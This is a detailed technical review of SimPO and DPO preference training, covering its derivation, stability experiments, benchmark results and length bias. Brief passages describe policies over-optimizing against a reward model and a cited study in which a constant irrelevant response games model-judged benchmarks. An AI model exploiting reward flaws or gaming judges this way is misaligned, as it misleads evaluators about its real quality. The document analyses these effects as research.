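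Meng and colleagues didn't search for the highest average in their own evaluations. For AlpacaEval 2 they sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, which favours probable tokens somewhat more than plain sampling does. For Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which takes the single most probable token at each step and never compares whole responses. Beam search with length normalization would have come much closer to maximizing the quantity that SimPO rewards. Chen and colleagues warn that their own measurements of ranking accuracy by average log-probability may not mean much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

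The match is much better when the two responses are about equally long, because the response with the higher total log-probability then usually has the higher average too. Meng and colleagues report that winners and losers had similar lengths in their Mistral-Instruct data, where the model being trained had written both responses. Their Mistral-Base data had a strong length bias, so the argument is weaker there.

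SimPO's reward also makes the loss easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues prove that a DPO policy gives the winner at least as high a summed log-probability as the loser only once the loss on the pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the loser's lead under the reference model. In the DPO example $c$ is 8, so the loss must fall to 0.37, and at 0.55 the ranking is still wrong. If the loser led by 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when its validation loss was lowest.

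The same algebra for SimPO gives a threshold of $-\log\sigma(-\gamma)$ for every pair, which is 1.31 when $\gamma = 1$. A SimPO loss below this threshold guarantees that the winner has the higher average log-probability. With DPO, one would need the reference model's probabilities to infer the ranking from the loss.

Even a perfect match between reward and generation on the training pairs would be weak evidence about new text. The model will almost never reproduce a 300-token response from the dataset word for word, so training on that response is useful only if it also makes other good responses more likely, which the match doesn't guarantee.

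### Better rankings can come with worse answers

If ranking pairs correctly by probability made a model write better, ranking accuracy and benchmark scores should rise together. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) provide data to test this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with DPO at several values of $\beta$, and also with a logistic loss on the summed log-probability, without a reference model or an imitation term. The table shows each model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs by summed log-probability and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

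| Training | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.005$ | 70.4% | 12.36 |
| Summed log-probability, no reference model | 69.7% | 12.84 |

Answers improved as ranking accuracy rose up to a point, after which the score fell while accuracy kept rising. The model trained without a reference model ranked pairs much more accurately than the best DPO model, but it scored lower and its outputs were about twice as long (745 against 359). A second model, Tulu 2 7B, reached its best score with a ranking accuracy of 53.6% and degenerated when a smaller $\beta$ raised its accuracy to 68%.

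Chen and colleagues saw the same reversal within a single training run. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together while the policy was still close to the reference model. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept improving and the loss on test data kept falling. They speculate that pushing the responses in a pair too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in its original training.

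These experiments mostly concern the summed log-probability, so they don't show that SimPO's average has the same problem. They do undermine the general assumption that a policy writes better because it ranks the training pairs better. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO by calculating examples in which one policy has both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another. The loss measures how well a policy predicts preference labels, while the win rate measures how often its own responses are preferred.

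Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's reward matched the labels on more held-out pairs than DPO's did, and took this as a sign that SimPO's reward generalizes better. They may be right, but the higher accuracy alone can't explain why SimPO's answers scored better.

### A different margin for every pair

The previous section showed how the reference model sets a different margin for each pair in length-normalized DPO. The same is true of ordinary DPO. Meng and colleagues write the number inside its sigmoid as

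$$\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ replaces SimPO's $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues think this built-in margin is probably why DPO didn't consistently improve when they added length normalization or a fixed margin.

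The two margins often have opposite signs. In the DPO example, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.1 × (−42 + 34) = −0.8, so the winner can trail by up to 8 in summed log-probability and still meet the target. Before preference training, the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues used ranked only 43.5% of held-out pairs correctly by summed log-probability, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would be negative for more than half of them. Some of those margins are negative only because the winner is longer than the loser. SimPO removes most of that length effect by averaging, and it requires a positive lead on every pair.

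As a result, the two methods begin training differently. In DPO, every pair starts with the same loss and a gradient weight of 0.5. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) describes the difference with a ratio, $e^{-u}$ in the previous section's notation, that can be used in a family of losses. The ratio starts at 1 for DPO and close to $e^{\gamma}$ for SimPO. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal average log-probabilities, SimPO's ratio is 2.72 and its gradient weight is 0.73, so it weights the pair's gradient more heavily than DPO does from the first step.

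SimPO's margin is constant, and DPO's depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two answers, which may have little to do with their quality. Neither margin therefore measures how much better the preferred answer is, though DPO's does allow for rare words or an unusual format. If the preferred answer has a style to which the model assigns low probability, SimPO needs a larger change in the model's probabilities to reach its target.

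### Deriving the loss from maximum entropy

DPO's loss follows from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty. SimPO was published without a comparable derivation, and Meng and colleagues list a more rigorous theoretical analysis as future work. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, propose one. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses:

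$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. From here the steps are the same as in DPO. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

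The last term again cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This loss needs no reference model, but its reward is the summed log-probability, not the average. Liu and colleagues had already proved that it corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and it did worse than DPO in their experiments. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalization and the target margin don't follow from the derivation. They add both afterwards for practical reasons, using normalization to stop the policy from exploiting length and the target margin as a fixed substitute for DPO's varying margin. Their statement that SimPO "can be derived as" maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is too strong, because the derivation leaves out the two features that distinguish SimPO from earlier losses.

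The entropy bonus in the derivation regularizes the policy towards a model that produces random strings of tokens. If responses have a maximum length, there is a finite number of them, and maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from a model that gives every possible response equal probability. DPO's penalty instead keeps the policy near a model that already writes well.

One can get closer to SimPO by including length normalization in the objective from the start. Suppose each response earns a bonus of $-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Maximizing the expected reward plus this bonus, with probabilities that must add up to one, gives

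$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} + \lambda(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels. The first term is SimPO's reward. The second doesn't cancel unless the responses are equally long, but it is tiny for responses of realistic length. With $\beta = 2$, it changes the reward difference by only about 0.001 for responses of 300 and 250 tokens. So SimPO without its margin is very nearly the solution to a length-normalized entropy objective. This is a tidier result, but it assumes the division by length instead of explaining it, and the margin still has no derivation. SimPER, a later objective based on inverse perplexity, has a separate justification in a theorem about total variation distance.

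### Testing the entropy bonus in online training

If the entropy bonus were what made SimPO work, it might also replace the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. Çağatan and Akgün tested this in online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses. SimPO trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs.

The experiments used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and the TL;DR dataset, where the task is to summarize Reddit posts. The training algorithm was RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and the others used the length-normalized entropy bonus from the previous paragraphs. The bonus was divided by length because otherwise the policy could increase it just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

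The main danger in such training is over-optimization, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward model, so its reward keeps rising while its responses get worse.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, learning rate 1e-6 | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 1e-7, better than SFT |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at 1e-7 and 5e-8, never better than SFT |
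| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 1e-7 |

Even the successful runs are weak evidence that the bonus helped. Pythia 1B did about as well at a learning rate of 1e-7 with the bonus set to zero, so the low learning rate was enough to keep it stable. The bonus also tended to shrink during stable runs and grow during over-optimized ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it protected the policy.

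Çağatan and Akgün explain this by how the two terms change when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back. Drifting towards unlikely text can increase the total reward under the entropy bonus, because the bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable. Çağatan and Akgün also limited the size of each update much more tightly, but Pythia 2.8B still over-optimized.

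In another test they reversed the sign of the bonus, so the policy earned extra reward for a high average log-probability, the same expression as SimPO's reward. This kept Pythia 1B stable at 1e-6 for two of the six strengths they tried, and the better of the two had win rates close to those with the KL penalty. For Pythia 2.8B, none of the six strengths produced a stable improvement. The entropy bonus therefore seems to have contributed to the smallest model's failure, but reversing its sign isn't a dependable fix.

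Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed. The middle-sized model, Pythia 2.8B, oddly did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, and they acknowledge that this could be partly chance. Still, it failed at all six strengths of the entropy bonus, which is harder to attribute to one unlucky run. The experiments cover a single task with summaries of at most 53 tokens. They also tried a dialogue dataset, but dropped it because they couldn't get DPO to work reliably on it.

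### Why offline SimPO is more stable

The online failures imply that something other than entropy must keep SimPO stable offline. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed dataset and a fixed target margin provide some of the stability that a reference model provides online. While training Pythia 1B with DPO, they tracked the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. This difference stayed within a fairly narrow range, so they argue that a constant margin could play a similar role.

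However, they plotted the average over each batch of pairs, which hides most of the variation between pairs. In a batch of 64 independent pairs, for example, the average would vary only one-eighth as much as the individual values. Margins on individual pairs could therefore differ widely even when the averages stay within a narrow range.

Çağatan and Akgün also suggest that the reference model may set smaller margins for easy pairs and larger ones for hard pairs. If easy pairs are those the reference model already ranks correctly, the formula for $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ implies the reverse, because the margin is positive on those pairs and negative on the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

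Their own offline experiments suggest that the learning rate matters more than the margin for stable training. They trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with SimPO at a learning rate of 1e-6, which works well for DPO, using $\gamma$ values from 0 to 2. Every run over-optimized, the responses' log-probabilities fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2e-7 SimPO performed much better and a suitable margin helped, so in these runs the margin was useful only when training was already stable. The safe learning rate also depends on the model and the data, since Meng and colleagues successfully trained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at the same 1e-6.

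## The original benchmark comparisons

Theory only partly supports the average log-probability reward, so the case for SimPO depends mainly on how well models trained with it answer prompts. In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

### Four settings and eight rivals

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" uses two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each trained in a Base and an Instruct setting. In the Base settings, the pretrained model was trained with SFT on UltraChat-200k, a dataset of example conversations, and then on UltraFeedback's own preference pairs. All of this data is public. The Instruct settings started from versions that the models' developers had already trained to follow instructions. These models are stronger, but it is unclear whether their earlier training included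 preference training.

In the Instruct settings, Meng and colleagues used PairRM to choose each preference pair from five responses sampled from the starting model at a temperature of 0.8. They did this only once, before training.

The original benchmarks compared SimPO with DPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, ORPO, KTO and R-DPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. R-DPO adds a length term to DPO's loss, which weakens the training signal from a pair when the preferred response is longer and strengthens it when the preferred response is shorter.

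Meng and colleagues trained models with every method for one pass through the data, using a batch size of 128. For each method, they tried four learning rates and several values of its own hyperparameters. They warn that earlier papers may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported weak baselines. For Llama-3-Base, they chose the AlpacaEval 2 sampling temperature by testing DPO and then used it for every method, which if anything favours DPO. They also released models trained with SimPO and with rival methods, so other researchers can re-evaluate them.

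### Scores on the judged benchmarks

The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard, all in percent.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | Best rival | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Best rival | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 17.4 (R-DPO) | 21.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 (DPO) | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 (R-DPO) | 32.1 | 16.3 | 22.6 (CPO) | 21.0 |
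| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 18.2 (DPO) | 22.0 | 15.9 | 17.8 (IPO) | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 (R-DPO) | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.1 (R-DPO) | 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO came first in every setting. It beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and the best competing method by 3.6 to 4.8. The starting models scored 8.4, 17.1, 6.2 and 26.0, and in each setting DPO improved on the starting model by more than SimPO improved on DPO.

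R-DPO, which also corrects for length, was the only other method to beat DPO on this measure in any setting. But length normalization can't fully explain SimPO's lead, because RRHF ranks responses by the same average log-probability and trailed SimPO by at least 6.8 points in every setting.

Meng and colleagues list standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points for the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of SimPO and DPO. A standard error is how much a score would typically change with a different sample of prompts. If these figures also apply to the length-controlled win rates and the two models' errors are independent, SimPO's leads over DPO are 2.2 to 4.1 times the standard error of the difference. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain SimPO's lead in all four settings.

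The Arena-Hard results are more mixed. SimPO's largest lead over DPO was in Llama-3-Base, where it scored 23.4 against DPO's 15.9 and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap (21.6 to 25.4 for SimPO, 14.1 to 18.1 for DPO). In Llama-3-Instruct, the lead was only 1.2 points and the intervals mostly overlapped. In Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO 22.6 to 21.0, though those intervals also overlapped.

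Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's responses were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long responses because it has no length penalty. That seems plausible, but the same argument applies to SimPO's own lead over DPO:

| Setting | Length of SimPO's Arena-Hard responses relative to DPO's | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 25% longer | 7.5 |
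| Mistral-Base | 11% longer | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 4% longer | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 5% shorter | 1.2 |

SimPO's lead was larger where its responses were longer relative to DPO's. Four settings are too few to establish that length caused this, but length may explain much of the 7.5-point gap. Meng and colleagues describe the increase in length on Arena-Hard as only around 5%, which fits Mistral-Instruct but neither of the Base settings.

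The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores are better evidence than the raw win rates. In the two Mistral settings, where SimPO's responses were more than 20% longer than DPO's, controlling for length cut SimPO's lead from 8.3 to 6.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 5.3 in the other. In Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's responses were slightly shorter than DPO's, and it still led by 4.4 points. So length accounts for some of SimPO's advantage but probably not all of it.

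MT-Bench scores differed little between the methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO had the same average scores in all four settings, and with GPT-4 Turbo the largest difference was 0.3 on the ten-point scale. Meng and colleagues attributed such small differences to chance.

### Tests with fixed answers

Meng and colleagues also ran six tests that need no judge because each question has a known answer. Two of the tests cover common sense, and the others cover general knowledge, science, truthfulness and school mathematics.

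| Setting | DPO, average of six tests | SimPO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 59.16 | 59.27 | 63.42 (KTO) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 65.93 | 65.56 | 65.93 (DPO) |
| Llama-3-Base | 63.51 | 63.41 | 65.34 (ORPO) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 65.86 | 65.25 | 67.20 (CPO) |

SimPO was never the best method here, and its average was within 0.7 points of DPO's in every setting. It beat DPO on TruthfulQA by 1.7 to 6.0 points in three of the four settings, but its accuracy in mathematics fell below the starting model's in all four. These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training on chat responses may not improve. The similar averages therefore don't contradict the AlpacaEval 2 results, but they do limit those results to how a model answers open-ended prompts.

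### Better labels for Llama-3-Instruct

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with ArmoRM in place of PairRM as the labeller.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| R-DPO | 48.0 | 45.8 | 35.1 |
| IPO | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |

Changing the labeller from PairRM to ArmoRM had a larger effect than changing the loss from DPO to SimPO. The new labels raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 9.0 points and DPO's by 7.9, while SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's. DPO with ArmoRM's labels outscored SimPO with PairRM's.

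SimPO and DPO now had the same raw win rate of 47.5. SimPO's responses were 11% shorter, so its whole lead came from the length correction. If the correction works as intended, the lead is a real advantage, because a model that wins as often with shorter responses is presumably writing better ones. But as the first section described, the corrected score still changes somewhat when a model writes at a different length, so this lead is less secure than one that also appears in the raw win rate.

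Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the preference data is good. Their scores only partly support this. The raw gap between SimPO and DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero, and the range of Arena-Hard scores across the four methods in the table narrowed from 3.3 points to 1.5. However, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO grew slightly, and the weaker methods stayed far behind on that measure, with SLiC-HF, for example, reaching only 33.9.

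### Run time and memory

In the Llama-3-Base setting, on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation.

Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match SimPO's memory use, though they add that doing so isn't standard practice. The reference model and the responses don't change during training, so a program can compute the reference log-probabilities beforehand, store two numbers for each pair and unload the reference model. A single DPO run would still be slower because this computation takes time, but anyone who trains repeatedly on the same pairs can reuse the stored numbers.

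Tuning SimPO can easily take more time than its faster runs save. Meng and colleagues list three values of $\beta$ for DPO, which makes 12 combinations with the four learning rates. For SimPO they list two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, which makes 48. If each SimPO run takes 20% less time than a DPO run, trying every combination would still take about three times as long for SimPO as for DPO.

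### Tuning, repeated runs and shared preferences

The larger search also affects how fair the comparison is. If every combination of settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of 48 scores would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. SimPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2 are much larger than that, but a finer search can also find settings that are actually better, and the size of that benefit is unknown.

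Two comparisons suggest that hyperparameter tuning doesn't explain SimPO's whole lead. R-DPO's search also covered 48 combinations, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points. DPO scored 15.1 in Mistral-Base, close to the best score of 16.25 that Liu and colleagues reached in separate DPO experiments with a Mistral 7B model and the same dataset, so the DPO baseline doesn't look badly tuned, at least in that setting. For the ArmoRM rerun, however, SimPO's $\beta$ was 10, four times the largest value in the original search, and Meng and colleagues give new settings only for SimPO.

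*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports each baseline's best performance and doesn't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose the settings. It also states that development relied solely on automated metrics. Choosing the best settings by benchmark score and then reporting that score makes every method look a little better than it is, and the effect is usually larger for methods with more combinations of settings to try.

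Another weakness is that each score comes from one trained model. The standard errors and confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation in training, such as the order of the training pairs. If a second run of the same method differed by two points, a lead of four would be much less convincing. SimPO's lead over DPO appeared with two model families and two kinds of data, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs.

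The models that labelled the training data and judged the benchmarks may also share preferences that people don't have. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. PairRM's training data included UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's preferences could have influenced the Instruct settings too. All the methods trained on the same labels, but a method that fits the labels more closely would benefit more from any shared preference, and SimPO's reward matched the labels on more held-out pairs than DPO's.

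### Style and gaming in model-judged benchmarks

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested what affects the judge's scores in Arena-Hard. They name the SimPO paper among those that make broad claims based mainly on such benchmarks. They had the judge rate each response on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across four judge models, the style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

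The judge gave all these ratings together, so its overall preference may have coloured its rating of style. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the responses themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the best-scoring model's responses, altered them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every response | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
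| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A factual error lowered the score much less than shortening the response did. Shortening may have removed useful detail as well as padding, although the rewriting instructions were to keep every factual claim. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that longer responses helped SimPO on Arena-Hard.

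People partly share this bias. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Arena-Hard's correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks with known answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. Arena-Hard therefore seems to measure people's preferences reasonably well but correctness poorly.

Applying DPO to three SFT models raised their Arena-Hard scores by 4.6 to 22.8 points and lowered their scores on tests of world knowledge by 1.0 to 1.8 points. SimPO similarly produced large gains on judged benchmarks and little change in the average of the six fixed-answer tests.

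Meng and colleagues illustrate SimPO's advantage over DPO with an example in which the improvement is also largely in presentation. The prompt was a question about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model gave six numbered points, while the SimPO model grouped much the same content under three headings. Meng and colleagues found the grouped version easier to read, and other readers may well prefer it.

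Scores on these benchmarks can also be inflated deliberately. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that SimPO's scores came from exploiting the judge this way, but someone still has to read a model's responses, because a high score alone can't establish that they are good.

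Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks cover a limited range of prompts and that model judges may be biased. They say SimPO's models are competitive on WildBench, which covers a wider range of prompts, drawn from real users' requests, but still uses a model as the judge. As a more direct check, they submitted a Gemma-2 model trained with SimPO to Chatbot Arena for human votes.

### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in 2025 and 2026

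Researchers kept using both benchmarks to compare training methods. In *SimPER*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for their successor to SimPO, along with results from ten tests on a public leaderboard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Arena-Hard to examine judge reliability and found that less consistent judges tended to produce wider confidence intervals.

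In 2024, AlpacaEval 2 was already a doubtful guide to a model's overall ability. In the leaderboard scores that Meng and colleagues reproduce, their 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scored 44.7 with SimPO and 40.3 with DPO. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored 40.5, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct scored 34.4. A few hours of preference training is unlikely to have made the small model more capable than these. Comparisons between two versions of the same small model, like most of those in the SimPO paper, are easier to defend because the two have nearly the same knowledge and differ mainly in how they answer.

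Arena-Hard has since changed its prompts, baseline and judge, so scores on version 2.0 aren't comparable with those from 2024. According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), its documentation now lists Gemini 2.5 with a statistical correction for style as the official judge, and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. Yorke had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same responses from two models to the 500 new prompts. Three runs with identical instructions gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But between any two runs, the outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved little because most of these changes cancelled out.

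Yorke chose two models for their similar strength, so close calls were common and the 21.2% figure is probably higher than usual. The instability matters more for preference labels, where each verdict counts, than for a benchmark average. But even a one-point change can matter when models score close together, and the same three runs ranked one of the models 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

Changing the judge's instructions had a larger effect in some cases. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the score fell by about four points, as much as some of SimPO's leads over DPO. Such a change would probably shift the scores of two similar models in the same direction, so it would affect a model's absolute score more than its lead over a rival. The 2024 version of Arena-Hard used a different judge, but if its scores varied by a similar amount between runs, SimPO's 1.2-point lead over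 DPO in Llama-3-Instruct would be too small to interpret, while its 7.5-point lead in Llama-3-Base would not.

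## Tests that remove or transplant length normalization and the margin

SimPO's benchmark lead over DPO could come from length normalization, the margin or the absence of a reference model. To separate these effects, Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the margin from SimPO one at a time, and also added each to DPO.

### Removing each part from SimPO

The SimPO paper removes length normalization and the margin separately in the two Mistral settings. One variant scores a response by its summed log-probability instead of the average, and another keeps the average but sets the margin $\gamma$ to zero. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

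| Training | Mistral-Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, summed log-probability | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO without length normalization did worse than DPO in both settings, and in Mistral-Instruct it beat the starting model by only 2 points. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in its output.

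Removing the margin lowered SimPO's score by 4.7 points in Mistral-Base, which is most of its 6.4-point lead over DPO. In Mistral-Instruct, the drop was 1.2 points, about one standard error, and SimPO without the margin still led DPO by 4.1 points. The average log-probability therefore accounts for most of the lead in Mistral-Instruct, while in Mistral-Base the lead also depends on the margin.

The best settings required the winner to lead by 0.8 per token in Mistral-Base ($\gamma = 1.6$, $\beta = 2$) but by only 0.12 in Mistral-Instruct ($\gamma = 0.3$, $\beta = 2.5$). Setting $\gamma$ to zero therefore changed the Mistral-Instruct loss very little.

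### Summing also changes the scale of the reward

Replacing the average with the sum introduces a length bias and also multiplies the reward by the number of tokens. With the Mistral-Base settings, SimPO gives a pair of 300-token responses a gradient weight of 0.82 if the winner's average log-probability is 0.05 higher than the loser's, and 0.85 if it is 0.05 lower.

With summed log-probabilities, the winner leads by 15. Multiplying by $\beta = 2$ gives 30, so the weight is practically zero. If the loser led by the same amount, the weight would be practically one. The loss would then give practically no weight to almost every pair that the model already ranks correctly, and full weight to the rest.

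A much smaller $\beta$ would correct the scale of the summed reward. Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and CPO, which both use sums, but they list no separate $\beta$ for the summed variant of SimPO. If $\beta$ stayed near 2, a badly scaled reward may have caused part of that variant's drop in performance.

Length normalization probably didn't cause all of the shortfall, because the model that Liu and colleagues trained on summed log-probabilities also performed worse than their best DPO model.

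CPO, which sums log-probabilities instead of averaging them and has a tuned $\beta$, scored 9.8 in Mistral-Base and 23.8 in Mistral-Instruct, well below SimPO. But CPO also has an imitation term, which can lower these scores by itself. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO in their rerun with ArmoRM's labels, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4, although accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

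### Average log-probability and response length

Meng and colleagues tested for length bias more directly by measuring how strongly a trained model's average log-probability rises with response length on held-out data. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every longer response has a higher average and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| Training | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|
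| SimPO, summed log-probability | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 0.34 |

The starting model's correlation was similar to SimPO's, so SimPO seems to have added little length bias. DPO falls in between because its log ratio removes only some of the effect of length.

The training pairs help explain the high value for the summed variant. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in the UltraFeedback pairs average 269 tokens and losers 235. When winners are longer, training on summed log-probabilities has to inflate the probabilities of long responses. In the pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated for its own training, winners were slightly shorter on average, at 357 tokens against 366 for losers.

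Meng and colleagues also sorted the UltraFeedback training pairs by the difference in length between winner and loser. SimPO gave winners the higher reward at every length difference, and by more than the starting model did. The summed variant gave losers the higher reward when the winner was shorter.

This comparison favours SimPO, because Meng and colleagues measured every model by the average log-probability, which only SimPO was trained on. If they had used the summed log-probability, most short preferred responses would already score higher than the rejected ones. SimPO's positive differences mainly confirm that training reduced its loss on its training pairs. The correlations are better evidence because they come from held-out responses.

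However, neither measurement predicts how long a model's own answers will be. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO's answers are about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite DPO's higher correlation.

### Does SimPO exploit length?

Meng and colleagues claim "minimal length exploitation" for SimPO because its answers aren't significantly longer than those of the starting model or DPO. Their detailed results support this in only one of the four settings. The table gives the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval 2, and how many points the length correction added to each method's raw win rate.

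| Setting | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Correction for DPO | Correction for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1477 | 1868 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1676 | 1808 | 2193 | +1.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1082 | 1585 | 1795 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1920 | 1883 | 1825 | +2.4 | +4.2 |

SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, and in Mistral-Base they were twice as long as the starting model's. Llama-3-Instruct was the exception. Meng and colleagues claim that SimPO does not significantly increase answer length, but the summary table they cite includes only that setting.

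The SimPO paper says a stronger indicator that SimPO does not exploit length is that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. In Mistral-Instruct, however, the raw rate was 34.8 and the length-controlled rate was 32.1. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, and the gap is wider than SimPO's in three of them. If this gap measured length exploitation, DPO would exploit length less than SimPO in most of the experiments.

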